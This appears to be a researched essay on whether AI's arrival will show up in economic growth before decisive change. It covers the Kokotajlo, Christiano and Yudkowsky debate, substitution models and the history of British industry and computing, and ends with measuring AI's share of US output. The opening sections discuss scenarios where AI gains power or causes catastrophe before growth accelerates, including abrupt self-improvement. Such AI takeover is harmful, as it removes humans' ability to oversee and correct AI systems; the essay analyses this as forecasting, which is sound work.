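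Kokotajlo's historical example is European empire. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but he dates the strong pickup in world growth to only around 1850. A critic in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* replied that growth was already accelerating by 1700, citing world population growth of 0.18% a year then and 0.41% by 1820. Kokotajlo agreed that one should look at the most advanced countries instead of the world, but thought most of his points still held. He also warns against relying heavily on such analogies. The example shows that power can shift before growth does, but it is little evidence of how often this happens.

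A more general objection is that there are far more ways to be economically useful than to cause a catastrophe, so some growth should come first. Kokotajlo answers that a visible acceleration requires AI to automate an unusually large fraction of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that by then AI could plausibly cause one of the catastrophes. This is a fair reply to anyone certain that growth comes first, but it does not show that a catastrophe is more likely to come first.

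By Kokotajlo's account, Christiano was not convinced and still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return. He thought companies would develop AI products much faster than earlier products, so a system could raise output in the months or years before a substantially better one replaced it. Another reader cited the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt in support of Kokotajlo. They hold that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer can reduce output at first, because firms must pay to reorganise. If AI does the same, losses elsewhere could partly or wholly hide a new sector's early contribution, and the dates in the table would be too early.

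### Yudkowsky's view that output may barely move

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, went further in a 2021 debate with Christiano. He said he mainly expected world growth to stay near 5% a year until the world ended abruptly. He thought even fast AI progress would do little for output while people and their institutions were still in charge.

Regulation is the main reason. In his view, a lack of cleverness no longer limits much of the economy: researchers can design a vaccine in a day, but companies then wait years for permission to sell it, and laws prevent people from building houses however cheap the design. A better AI would face the same obstacles. He also thinks experimental systems can be far ahead of anything on the market, so the company whose AI ends the world might already have been able to build a true self-driving car, with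 regulatory approval still a few years away.

He also doubts that AI's effects must grow smoothly. The reaction in a nuclear pile dies down if each neutron causes slightly less than one further fission on average, and runs away if it causes slightly more. A system that improves itself might cross a similar threshold and have a far larger effect than its previous version. He therefore rejects the sector model's assumption of a constant growth rate. Without that assumption, the sector's past growth would not help predict the jump.

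Christiano replied that regulation is unlikely to stop every country from building factories, robots, solar panels and computers. He added that AI could have a large effect on output without most firms adopting it. Google was already about 1% of the American economy, and in his scenario it and its peers would be more like 10–20%. On sudden thresholds, he argued that if one system can improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month, and its owners would have used it. He thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, though perhaps too late to help. But he accepted that a sudden takeoff was likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then changed their minds.

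Yudkowsky agreed that 10% growth clearly due to AI would look like the start of Christiano's scenario. Ordinary growth would not be evidence against that scenario, because both men expect it to continue for some time. In the comments on *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, one reader points out that obstacles to deployment are a reason to doubt that AI will have large economic effects early on, but not a reason to think its abilities will jump. AI could improve gradually for years while regulation kept output flat.

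### Earlier signals than total output

Christiano's view and his critics' views therefore both imply that total output is a late signal. Kokotajlo thinks the stock market value of leading AI companies would be a better signal, since investors pay in advance for growth they expect. This would work even if regulators delayed the products, but the value would also rise in a bubble.

Other researchers measure what AI can do. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra considers it crucial how fast physical technologies such as batteries, materials and spacecraft improve, compared with when people did all the research. She considers world output important too, but more complicated than her argument needs. Even her measure may give little warning, because in the fast scenario she describes, AI software improves enormously within months while physical technology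 hardly changes. Tom Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* mainly measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson deliberately counts tasks that AI could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, which avoids the delays that separate Christiano from Kokotajlo.

Sales are the most direct evidence for the sector account. Christiano thinks the biggest question is how much revenue AI earns before it transforms the economy. If revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars, he thinks a slow takeoff is very likely. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, whether takeoff is slow depends heavily on how one values speculative investment in AI. A fast-growing sector can be visible in revenue long before it is visible in total growth, provided its prices do not fall as fast as its output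 rises.

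## When falling prices keep the fast sector's share small

A sector that starts at 0.1% of output and doubles every year makes up half of an economy growing by 3% a year after about ten years, but only if the price of its goods relative to everything else stays the same. If that price falls, whether the sector's share of value still rises depends on how easily its goods replace those of the old economy. The CES function gives an exact rule for when it does.

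### The value-share formula

Hanson combined his growth modes with the formula C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). Let x and y now stand for the quantities of old and new goods, and C for the final product that people get by using both. In a competitive market, buyers pay for each good what one more unit of it adds to C, so the price of the new good relative to the old one is (y/x)^(a − 1). Multiplying by the quantities gives the ratio of the two value shares, (y/x)^a. Since a equals (σ − 1)/σ:

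growth rate of the ratio of value shares = ((σ − 1)/σ) × (g_new − g_old)

The new sector's share rises if σ is above 1, stays fixed if σ is 1 and falls if σ is below 1. Economists have long known the same rule for the shares of income going to capital and labour. De La Grandville and Solow (2016), in *Capital-labour substitution and economic growth*, call it the standard proposition in the theory of distribution. Economists have used the elasticity of substitution mainly in that theory since John Hicks introduced it in 1932.

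The size of σ matters as well as the side of 1 it falls on. Take a sector that already has 10% of output and doubles every year, while the old economy grows by 3%:

| Elasticity σ | Yearly growth of the ratio of value shares | What happens to the 10% share |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | +66% | Reaches 90% in 6.6 years |
| 2 | +33% | Reaches 90% in 13 years |
| 1.1 | +6% | Reaches 90% in 73 years |
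| 1 | 0 | Stays at 10% |
| 0.5 | −66% | Falls to 1% in 3.6 years |

Even when the two sectors' goods are substitutes, falling prices can lengthen the period of coexistence from less than seven years to most of a lifetime. The value of 1.1 is roughly what Hanson's fit implies for industry.

When two sectors' goods are complements, fast growth in one sector adds little to total output. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that a sector with 10% of output grows tenfold while the rest of the economy stays constant. The power a is then −1, and total output rises from 1 to 1/(0.9 + 0.1/10), or about 1.10. The price of the sector's goods falls by almost 99%, so ten times the quantity sells for about an eighth of what the original quantity did. The sector's value share drops to about 1%. Just over half of the gain in total output comes from the first doubling, and even unlimited growth in the sector would raise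 total output only to 1/0.9, 11% more than at the start.

Measured growth in this economy could vary widely, depending on which prices statisticians use. At the starting prices, total output rises by 90%, because every extra unit is valued at a price buyers would no longer pay. At the final prices, it rises by only 1%. Statisticians who update their prices every year, as those in the United States do, would get close to the true 10% if the growth were spread over several years.

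The timing also differs from the case where a sector's prices hold up. With σ at 0.5, the sector that doubles every year adds 6.9 percentage points to growth when its share is 10%. Less than four years later, it adds only 0.7 points. Total growth would jump and then fade, even though the sector kept growing at the same rate.

### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol described how this works through wages. One of his examples was a half-hour horn quintet, which takes two and a half hours of labour to perform, as it did a century earlier. A car factory needs fewer hours of labour per car as its methods improve. As carmakers become more productive they pay higher wages, and orchestras must raise theirs too or lose their players, so concerts become more expensive relative to cars. This rise in the relative cost of slowly improving work is called Baumol's cost disease. If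 people keep buying concerts and cars in the same proportions, a growing share of the workforce has to play music, and the economy's growth rate falls towards that of the slower sector.

Despite the name, nobody needs to be poorer. The same workforce could still produce as many concerts as before and many more cars, but the economy loses its high growth rate.

Rachel Ngai and Christopher Pissarides extended the argument in 2007 to an economy of many sectors, each with its own rate of productivity growth. They showed that workers move towards the slower-improving sectors when goods are complements. If labour is the only input, a sector's relative price falls as fast as its relative productivity rises, which gives:

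growth rate of the ratio of workers, fast sector to slow = −(1 − σ) × (difference in productivity growth)

If productivity grows by 5% a year in one sector and 1% in another, and σ is 0.5, the ratio of workers in the fast sector to workers in the slow one falls by 2% a year, while the ratio of their outputs rises by 2%. A sector can therefore lose workers for decades while its output grows faster than that of the rest of the economy.

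### Why farming shrank as it improved

In American farming, TFP rose by 3.3% a year between 1950 and 2021, compared with about 1.2% for private business as a whole, according to figures that Jones and Tonetti (2026) compiled from government sources in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Yet farming's share of both workers and spending fell, because people eat only slightly more when food gets cheaper. If food were a good substitute for other things, farming's share of spending would have grown.

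Rising incomes also shrank farming's share, as they had in England before the cotton mills. In the CES function, people with more money buy more of everything in the same proportions, so it leaves out this effect. Anyone who estimated σ from farming's decline without allowing for income would therefore attribute too much of the decline to prices.

Economists also distinguish two reasons why workers left the land. Better farming pushed them out because fewer people were needed to grow food, while better industry pulled them out because more productive factories could offer higher wages. Relative prices help to tell the two apart. Food gets cheaper relative to manufactured goods when farm productivity rises faster than industrial productivity, and more expensive when it rises more slowly. Francisco Alvarez-Cuadrado and Markus Poschke used these prices in a 2011 study of twelve industrialised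 countries since the nineteenth century, and found that the pull was stronger until the early twentieth century and the push was stronger after about 1960.

Industry's early success in drawing workers from farms is hard to explain if manufactures and farm goods were complements. Ngai and Pissarides's reasoning implies that factories that improved faster than farms would then have needed a smaller share of the workforce. For industry to draw workers in, cheaper manufactures had to attract a larger share of spending, as they would if factory cloth replaced cloth that households had made for themselves. Early industry's share of total value could rise because industry took over existing work as well as making more of its own goods.

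Push and pull also overlap, since many of the machines that raised farm productivity came from factories. According to Jones and Tonetti, a 2024 study by Julieta Caunedo and Elisa Keller found that better equipment was the main reason labour moved out of farming and explained a third of the movement into services.

### Weak links in an automated economy

For AI, the goods that complement or replace each other are mostly tasks within production. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled AI this way in 2019, as automation that lets machines take over more and more tasks. In their model, tasks that still need people can hold growth back even when machines do most of the work. Growth can explode if AI fully automates both the production of goods and the production of ideas.

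Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have since built a more detailed version and fitted it to American data. In each task, machines and workers are perfect substitutes, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of 0.3, which makes every task a weak link. Even if output is unlimited in every task but one, the remaining task limits total output. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices at great speed while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

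In this model, machines' share of income falls when they get better at tasks they already perform, but rises when they take over more tasks. The share falls in the first case because the price of the machines' services drops faster than firms increase their use of them. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu showed in 2024 that the two effects can balance, so that the economy grows steadily with automation far from complete.

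The United States roughly fits this pattern. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines performed 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Capital's share of income, however, was 35% in 1950, only 33% in 2000, and 42% in 2023. The share that goes to computers has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3.0%, despite the enormous increase in computing power.

Their estimate of automated tasks is the weakest part of the evidence, because they got it by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. With the baseline estimate, machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, that lower bound falls to 0.1 points. The computer share doesn't depend on this estimate, so it is better evidence that more computing power doesn't necessarily bring a larger share of value.

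Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if AI made some existing tasks infinitely productive while the output of all other tasks stayed the same. Software is about 2% of American GDP. Unlimited software would raise GDP by 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less if σ is 0.3. They put all the cognitive work that people do at a third of GDP. Unlimited output of that work would raise GDP by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, by half if σ is 0.5, and to 3.4 times its level if σ is 0.75.

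These estimates of the gains are probably too low for cognitive work, because the displaced workers would find other work. If they all moved to the tasks that people still perform, and did them as well as the workers already there, the labour in those tasks would double. At σ = 0.3, GDP would then rise by nearly half instead of less than a fifth, even if no machines moved. This would still be a one-time gain rather than a permanently higher growth rate, and it would be smaller in practice because many office workers would be less good at jobs such as electrical work than the people already doing them.

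### Simulations of faster automation

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth accelerates if automation speeds up the search for new ideas, because new ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks. But ideas also get harder to find. In their equation, when the stock of ideas doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes eight times as much research.

One simulation assumes that machines keep improving as they have in American private business, and the other assumes that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. In the slower simulation, growth rises from 2.0% to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. In the faster one, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in that simulation becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The faster simulation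 starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the slower one's starting rate, so it shows what would happen if all machines improved as fast as computers, rather than what is happening now.

Other economists have found ways that bottlenecks might matter less. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors whose discoveries help one another. Better software can speed up research on hardware, for example, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. In this model, growth explodes if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if automation spreads to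 further tasks fast enough.

Much of the gap between six years and several decades comes from how the two models treat research. Jones and Tonetti assume that researchers use the same final product as everyone else, so research is automated only as fast as production in general. Davidson and colleagues allow software research to be automated faster. Their assumption seems more realistic for software, since AI companies already use AI heavily in their own research. But faster software research might do less to speed up research that depends on slow physical experiments.

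An accelerating sector can also have a large effect on growth without much effect on output. Suppose the sector's growth rate is proportional to its size raised to a power ν, so that its output reaches infinity on a finite date. This is hyperbolic growth, as in Roodman's model of the world economy. If the sector's goods are complements to the rest, its value share shrinks roughly in proportion to its size raised to the power (1 − σ)/σ. Its growth contribution therefore rises without limit if ν is greater than (1 − σ)/σ, or equivalently if:

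σ > 1/(1 + ν)

Tom Houlden, one of Davidson's co-authors, gives this condition in a March 2026 note about an economy with one hyperbolic and one exponential factor. If ν were 0.55, as Roodman estimated for the world economy, σ would have to be above about 0.65. If σ were 0.3, ν would have to be above 2.3, which means the sector's growth rate would have to rise at least fivefold each time the sector doubled.

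But the growth rate can become infinite even if output rises only a little. In the earlier example of a sector with 10% of output and σ at 0.5, a ν above 1 makes total growth rise without limit as the date approaches. Yet total output ends up only 11% higher, because the old economy still produces the same amount. Forecasts of a singularity in growth are therefore hard to interpret unless they also give the level of output.

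Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, conclude that complementarity can help machines take over every task. In their model, AI learns a task from data generated by doing that task. If tasks are strong complements, firms have to keep doing the ones machines are bad at, which supplies the data machines need to improve. If tasks are easier to substitute for each other, firms can concentrate on what machines already do well, and the other tasks may never generate enough data. When the amount of capital is fixed, full automation still takes a very long time, because people keep a slowly shrinking set of tasks that machines could do but are too expensive to use for. Once firms can accumulate capital, growth becomes explosive in finite time. These results depend heavily on whether doing a task generates the right data, which seems more plausible for office work than for caring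 for the sick.

### All essential tasks or only some

Most published estimates of σ are below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that argues for an average of 0.3, a study that found 0.5 to 0.7, and another that found about 0.4 to 0.5. All of these measure substitution between capital and labour, which is easier than substitution between tasks because firms can also move tasks from workers to machines. The estimates are therefore upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, and they support treating tasks as complements.

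Evidence from periods when machines could do only some of what workers did is less informative about an economy with very capable AI. If machines could do every task, firms would no longer need workers to relieve a bottleneck, and Jones and Tonetti's model then produces explosive growth even with σ at 0.3. Whether most people would gain from this depends on who owns the machines. The model also has a fixed list of tasks, so it leaves little room for new goods that people might want instead of the old ones. Jones and Tonetti report that a version in which people value new goods made many of the same predictions, but they left it for future work.

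Growth eventually slows if even a few tasks always need people. Suppose machines can never do 5% of tasks. At σ = 0.3, infinite productivity in the other 95% would multiply total output by about 3.6 if output from the remaining 5% stayed the same. After that, growth would fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year. Their candidates for such work include running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Capable robots could presumably do the rewiring. The other two are harder to judge because people may want a human to do them however good the machines become.

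Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that this disagreement about bottlenecks explains much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI optimists. Some survey evidence supports this. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will improve. The timing of automation also matters. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows, and largely for that reason predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

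Growth figures may not settle the dispute for a long time. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the economy follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or 3% of tasks always need people.

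## British industry and American computers, two fast sectors slow to show in national output

A fast-growing sector should have little effect on national growth for decades if it starts small and its prices fall. Economists have measured two such sectors closely enough to test this: British industry from about 1760, led by cotton and later steam, and American computing from the 1970s.

### The revision of British growth

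British cotton output grew more than twentyfold between 1770 and 1815, or about 7% a year. Iron output grew by about 3% a year, and most other industries with usable records grew by 0.7% to 2.4%. The growth rate of industry as a whole therefore depends on how much weight cotton gets.

The economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the standard older estimates in 1962. They put growth in British output per head at about 1.1% a year in 1780–1801 and 1.6% in 1801–31, which fit the idea of a sudden take-off. Harley's *British Industrialization Before 1841* (1982) found that industry had grown about a third more slowly than previously thought, at roughly 1.6% a year up to 1815 and 3% from then until 1841. Nicholas Crafts also lowered the estimates for national income, cutting growth per head in 1780–1801 to 0.35% a year. Crafts and Harley defended their results in *Output growth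 and the British industrial revolution* (1992).

The revision mostly changed the estimated starting point. Wrigley points out in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* that estimates of the economy's size in the mid-nineteenth century have hardly changed since Deane and Cole. If growth was slower but the end point is the same, the economy must have started out larger. Harley puts industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century at nearly twice the earlier figure, which makes the first mills a smaller part of industry than historians had supposed.

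### How the choice of weights changes measured growth

Measured growth depends on which year's prices statisticians use, and the choice matters a great deal for cotton. Suppose a country makes 5 units of cotton goods and 95 units of other manufactures, each priced at 1. Over the next 45 years, cotton output grows twentyfold and other output doubles, while the price of cotton goods falls to a fifth of the price of other manufactures. Harley finds that the relative price of calico fell by about this much between the early 1780s and the late 1820s.

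| Prices used | Output at start | Output at end | Growth per year | Cotton's share at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year's | 100 | 290 | 2.4% | 34% |
| Last year's | 96 | 210 | 1.7% | 10% |

The quantities are the same in both rows, and the gap comes only from how the cotton goods are priced. A common compromise, the Fisher index, takes the geometric mean of the two increases and gives growth of 2.1% a year.

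Deane and Cole's textile index used weights from 1801. Harley observes that by 1841 cotton seems to make up three quarters of that index, although its actual share of value added in textiles was only about 40%. Such old weights overstate the size of a fast-growing sector with falling prices, and they make the acceleration in total output look bigger and earlier than it was.

The German economist Walther Hoffmann's older industrial index had a different problem. He had no data for many industries, and in effect assumed that they had grown as fast as the average of those he could measure. This raised the weights of cotton and iron from about 6% each to 12%. Cotton grew by 7% a year and most other trades by 1% or 2%, so the extra weight on cotton alone adds about a third of a percentage point to measured industrial growth.

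Better figures for each industry's weight in output are hard to find for the eighteenth century. David MacPherson, a contemporary, estimated that in 1783 cotton made up just under 2% of industrial output and iron 23%, excluding building, food and drink.

### Was change confined to a few industries?

The historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson attacked the new estimates in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1990). They argued that the estimates omit, or rely on guesses for, trades that changed a great deal, such as glass, pottery, chemicals and many services, and that they miss improvements in quality and small firms that left no records. They thought nearly all of these errors make growth look too slow, so the errors do not cancel out.

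Berg and Hudson also rejected the division into modern and traditional sectors. Wool and paper makers improved their methods but grew slowly, while coal mining and building grew fast with old methods. This is a serious objection to the sector account, which identifies the new way of producing by its high growth rate. If they are right, some of the new economy was in slow-growing trades, where the sector account would miss it.

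Feinstein and Thomas (2001), in *A Plea for Errors*, want critics of the data to show that errors exist and that they are large enough to overturn the conclusion. The size of the total error depends heavily on whether the component errors are independent. In their example, Simon Kuznets's estimates of American national income between the wars, the margins of error for the components imply an error of 18.6% in the total if all the mistakes go the same way, but only 6.1% if they are independent. Berg and Hudson's case needs the mistakes to go the same way. Pol Antràs and Hans-Joachim Voth estimated productivity from wages and other payments to inputs, without using the disputed output figures, and also found slow growth, as Crafts (2002) reports in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*. This suggests that any shared bias is not very large.

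In *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution* (1997), Temin used trade data to argue that productivity had probably risen in British industries other than cotton and iron. Britain kept exporting pottery, silverware, soap and stationery. If only cotton and iron had become more productive, it should have specialised in exporting them and imported its other manufactures.

Harley and Crafts (2000), in *Simulating the Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, replied with a computer model of British trade. They argued that a growing population needed imported food, and that cotton exports could not pay for all of it because foreigners would buy much more cloth only at much lower prices. The older exports helped to pay, and they kept their customers because foreign goods were poor substitutes. In a working version of the model, exports of miscellaneous manufactures rise 2.3-fold between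 1770 and 1841 without any improvement in production methods, close to the actual 2.1-fold. But the output of those manufactures rises only 2.8-fold, compared with an estimated fourfold in reality, and metal exports rise 31-fold instead of 4.5-fold. The reply shows that the trade data are compatible with narrow change, but it does not rule out a good deal of improvement outside cotton and iron.

Both sides can accept that cotton alone added very little to national growth. Donald McCloskey, Crafts and Harley estimated that cotton contributed 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points a year to national productivity growth between 1780 and 1860. Adding wool, iron, shipping, canals and railways brings the figure to between 0.34 and 0.52 points.

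Some of the gain from British spinning machines also went to foreign customers. Britain exported much of its cloth, and between 1800 and 1850 the price of its exports fell by nearly half relative to the price of its imports, according to figures by Albert Imlah that Harley cites. As a result, British real income rose by less than British output.

### Steam's contribution by period

Steam had many more uses than spinning machines, so we might expect its effect to appear in national output sooner. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) measured that effect by growth accounting, which divides growth in output per worker between extra capital per worker and higher TFP. He multiplied the growth of steam horsepower per worker by the share of national income that engines earned, then added the savings from cheaper steam power. In 1850–70, horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year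 and engines earned 1.2% of income, so the extra engines added 0.06 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker. Cheaper power added another 0.06. He treated railways similarly.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
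| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam made no noticeable difference to British growth until after 1830, more than sixty years after James Watt patented his engine in 1769, and then mainly through railways. Even at its peak, it added less than half a percentage point to annual growth, and revisions to a single year's growth in modern statistics can be that large.

Steam was slow to show in British national output even though it grew steadily. British steam power rose from 5,000 horsepower in 1760 to about 9.7 million in 1907, and growth averaged at least about 4% a year between each of the dates for which Crafts gives figures. Few technologies have kept up their growth rate for so long. But steam started out tiny and only drew level with water power in 1830. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, then £8 by 1870, after better boilers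 had made high-pressure engines practical. Watt's engines burned 12.5 pounds of coal for work that high-pressure engines later did with 5. An older calculation by the historian Nick von Tunzelmann implies that without Watt's engine, British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower.

Growth accounting doesn't measure how much slower the economy would have grown without steam. It credits steam with everything that engines earned, although investors would otherwise have put some of their money into waterwheels or canals. It also leaves out steam's effects on other industries. After 1861, for instance, a new type of engine with smoother power made it easier to build large factories close together, and steamships cut the cost of trade. Crafts thinks these side effects were much larger after 1850 than before, so counting them would make steam's contribution larger but not earlier.

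### Computers and the productivity statistics

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists called this the Solow paradox. In 1994 Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, then at the Federal Reserve, argued that there was not much of a paradox because computers were only about 2% of the capital that American businesses owned. Even very fast growth in computing power could therefore add only a few tenths of a percentage point to output growth.

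Their later work covered all information and communications technology (ICT), which includes software and telecommunications equipment. They counted both the extra ICT capital that businesses used and the productivity gains of the firms that made it. Crafts gives their results as revised in 2002:

| Period | Growth of labour productivity | ICT's contribution, percentage points | ICT capital's share of income |
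|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–90 | 1.36% | 0.68 | 3.3% |
| 1991–95 | 1.54% | 0.87 | 5.3% |
| 1996–2001 | 2.43% | 1.79 | 6.3% |

Between the last two periods, ICT's contribution to productivity growth rose by 0.92 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.89-point rise in productivity growth itself. The combined contribution of everything else barely changed.

The first row is more surprising because, by these estimates, ICT already accounted for half of productivity growth in the years when Solow could not see it. This is partly because the estimates cover much more than the computers that Solow and the 1994 study discussed. Growth from other sources had also fallen sharply in the 1970s, so ICT was replacing lost growth instead of adding to the total. The earlier share formulas assumed that the old economy keeps growing at a constant rate. If its growth slows, a new sector can become important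 without any acceleration in total output.

The delay looks short compared with steam's. Crafts notes that steam engines and railways together did not reach the share of income that ICT had in the 1980s until the third quarter of the nineteenth century. Even then they added less to growth, because steam capital was growing more slowly. He had already called ICT's contribution before 1995 relatively large in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001). He suggests that the real puzzle is why people expected so much from computers so soon.

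Some of ICT's lead comes from better measurement. American statisticians adjust computer prices for performance, and nobody has done the same for steam engines. Crafts estimates that this adjustment adds nearly 0.2 points a year to ICT's contribution. Without it, ICT's lead would be smaller but would not disappear. He also warned in his 2002 paper that the business cycle may have inflated the figures for the late 1990s. Observers at the time could not easily have told a new trend from a boom.

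### Why semiconductors stayed a small part of the economy

Semiconductors were the fastest-improving part of ICT. Oliner and Sichel estimated in 2000 that productivity in chipmaking rose by about 31% a year in 1974–90, doubling about every two and a half years. It then rose by 22% a year in 1991–95 and 45% a year in 1996–99. Yet chipmakers' share of business output in those three periods was only 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.9%.

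Chip prices fell almost as fast as productivity rose, which offset most of the growth in quantity. If prices fell exactly as fast as productivity rose, a tripling of the share over about 15 years implies an elasticity of substitution of roughly 1.25. This estimate is probably too high because it attributes every new use for chips, including the personal computer, to lower prices.

Even so, the sector contributed a lot to growth for its size. In 1996–99, chipmaking was less than 1% of business output but added almost 0.4 percentage points to annual productivity growth, about as much as steam and railways together did at their peak.

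Official statistics later missed much of the improvement. David Byrne, working with Oliner and Sichel, found that performance-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by more than 40% a year between about 2008 and 2013, while the official index fell by less than 10%. The official method tracked the price of each existing chip over time. Intel, the main producer, had largely stopped cutting the prices of its older chips when it released better ones, so the index missed most of what buyers gained by switching to new ones.

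Correcting the index would make chipmakers' real output grow much faster but would not change their value share. The effect on GDP would be limited because most chips go into other products. If chip output grew faster than recorded, computer makers also used more inputs than recorded, so they look less productive unless statisticians correct computer prices too. In a 2016 study, Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf found that such errors do not explain why American productivity growth slowed after 2004. The errors distorted total productivity growth more in the preceding decade, when American factories made more of the hardware, so correcting them makes the slowdown slightly larger.

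In the British case, careless price comparisons exaggerated progress. McCloskey compared a piece of cloth sold for 70 or 80 shillings in the 1780s with one sold for about 5 shillings in the 1850s. Harley objects that the first seems to have been a fancy muslin and the second an ordinary calico, which took a quarter as long to weave.

### Why one boost lasted longer

The boost from ICT lasted about a decade. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel estimate that ICT added about 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth in 1995–2004 but only about 0.6 in 2004–12, when productivity growth fell back to roughly its rate before 1995.

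Steam's contribution also fell by nearly half after 1870, but British growth did not return to its old rate. In the growth accounts Crafts uses, British GDP grew by 0.6% a year in 1760–80, 2.4% in 1831–73 and still 2.1% in 1873–99. By then the new sector included engineering, shipbuilding and chemicals, and industry and services employed most of the people who would once have farmed. According to Crafts in *The sources of British economic growth since the industrial revolution*, productivity growth had a second peak in the third quarter of the twentieth century, long after other sources of power had replaced steam.

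A single technology therefore seems a poor candidate for the new sector in a growth transition, even if it improves as fast as semiconductors. A series of new industries kept British growth up, and their combined share of value rose even as prices fell in the oldest of them. Computers reached almost every American workplace but didn't bring in enough new industries to keep growth up in the same way.

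It may be too soon to treat that difference as permanent. In 1830, about sixty years after Watt's and Arkwright's patents, British output per head had been growing by only about 0.5% a year for three decades, and someone judging industry by national output could reasonably have dismissed it. The first commercial microprocessor went on sale in 1971, so the comparable date for computing is 2031. If AI counts as a later stage of computing, the fading after 2004 may prove temporary.

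## The AI sector in today's national accounts

Official statistics have no category for AI. Statisticians record AI activity under data processing, cloud computing, software publishing, professional services and many other headings, so nobody can look up AI's share of output the way they can look up farming's. Figures for the United States range from under 1% to more than 2% of GDP, largely because they measure different things.

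### Investment, revenue, value added and productivity

Investment is what companies spend on data centres, chips and other lasting equipment, while revenue is what customers pay for AI services. The sector's value share has to be calculated from value added, which leaves out what a company buys from other producers. Productivity gains from using AI count towards the output of the sector that uses it.

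Revenue overstates the sector's size because labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from cloud companies, so part of a customer's payment counts as revenue for both the lab and the cloud company. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) explains that revenue is also hard to observe, because some labs are private and others are divisions of companies such as Google and Meta that do not report their AI units separately. The three largest public clouds took in about $350 billion over four quarters, but most of it probably still came from conventional services such as web hosting.

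The accounts also treat the same service differently depending on who buys it. If a household subscribes to ChatGPT, the payment counts as consumption and adds to GDP directly. If a carmaker subscribes, the payment is an intermediate input and adds to GDP only through the cars. Training a model on rented computers counts as investment because the accounts treat research and development as investment. Electricity for a data centre is not counted as investment, which covers only things that last more than a year, as The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* explains.

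AI's value added and its share of GDP can both rise without GDP growing. Suppose a law firm spends $1 million on AI services but does no more work than before and charges its clients the same. The firm's value added falls by $1 million, which cancels the gain at the AI company and its suppliers.

There is little sign yet of a broad productivity gain among AI users. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), reports that in experiments, AI tools consistently make workers more productive at particular tasks. But productivity growth in the industries most exposed to AI has stayed close to its earlier trend.

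### The AI island

The closest thing to a direct estimate of AI's value share is in *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper by Korinek and McKelvey (2026). They imagine all American data centres and AI research labs on an island that imports electricity and human labour and exports AI services to people and ordinary businesses. The island's GDP is the value of its final products minus the value of its imported inputs.

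The island does not export the AI tools it uses in its own research. Training counts as investment, because a trained model is an asset that improves later services. Chips and buildings are also investment, but the island imports them, so the investment and the imports cancel out in its GDP. AI GDP therefore excludes the construction boom and the profits of chip designers such as Nvidia.

Nobody publishes how much computing AI companies use in total, so Korinek and McKelvey start from estimates of data-centre electricity use. They combine these with the mix of chips in use and each chip's power consumption to estimate how many hours each type runs. Multiplying those hours by hourly rental prices gives the value of the computing, which rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025. They check this against a separate worldwide estimate based on chip sales. They consider the two consistent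 after allowing for the difference in geographic coverage, although the worldwide figure grew faster, by 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025.

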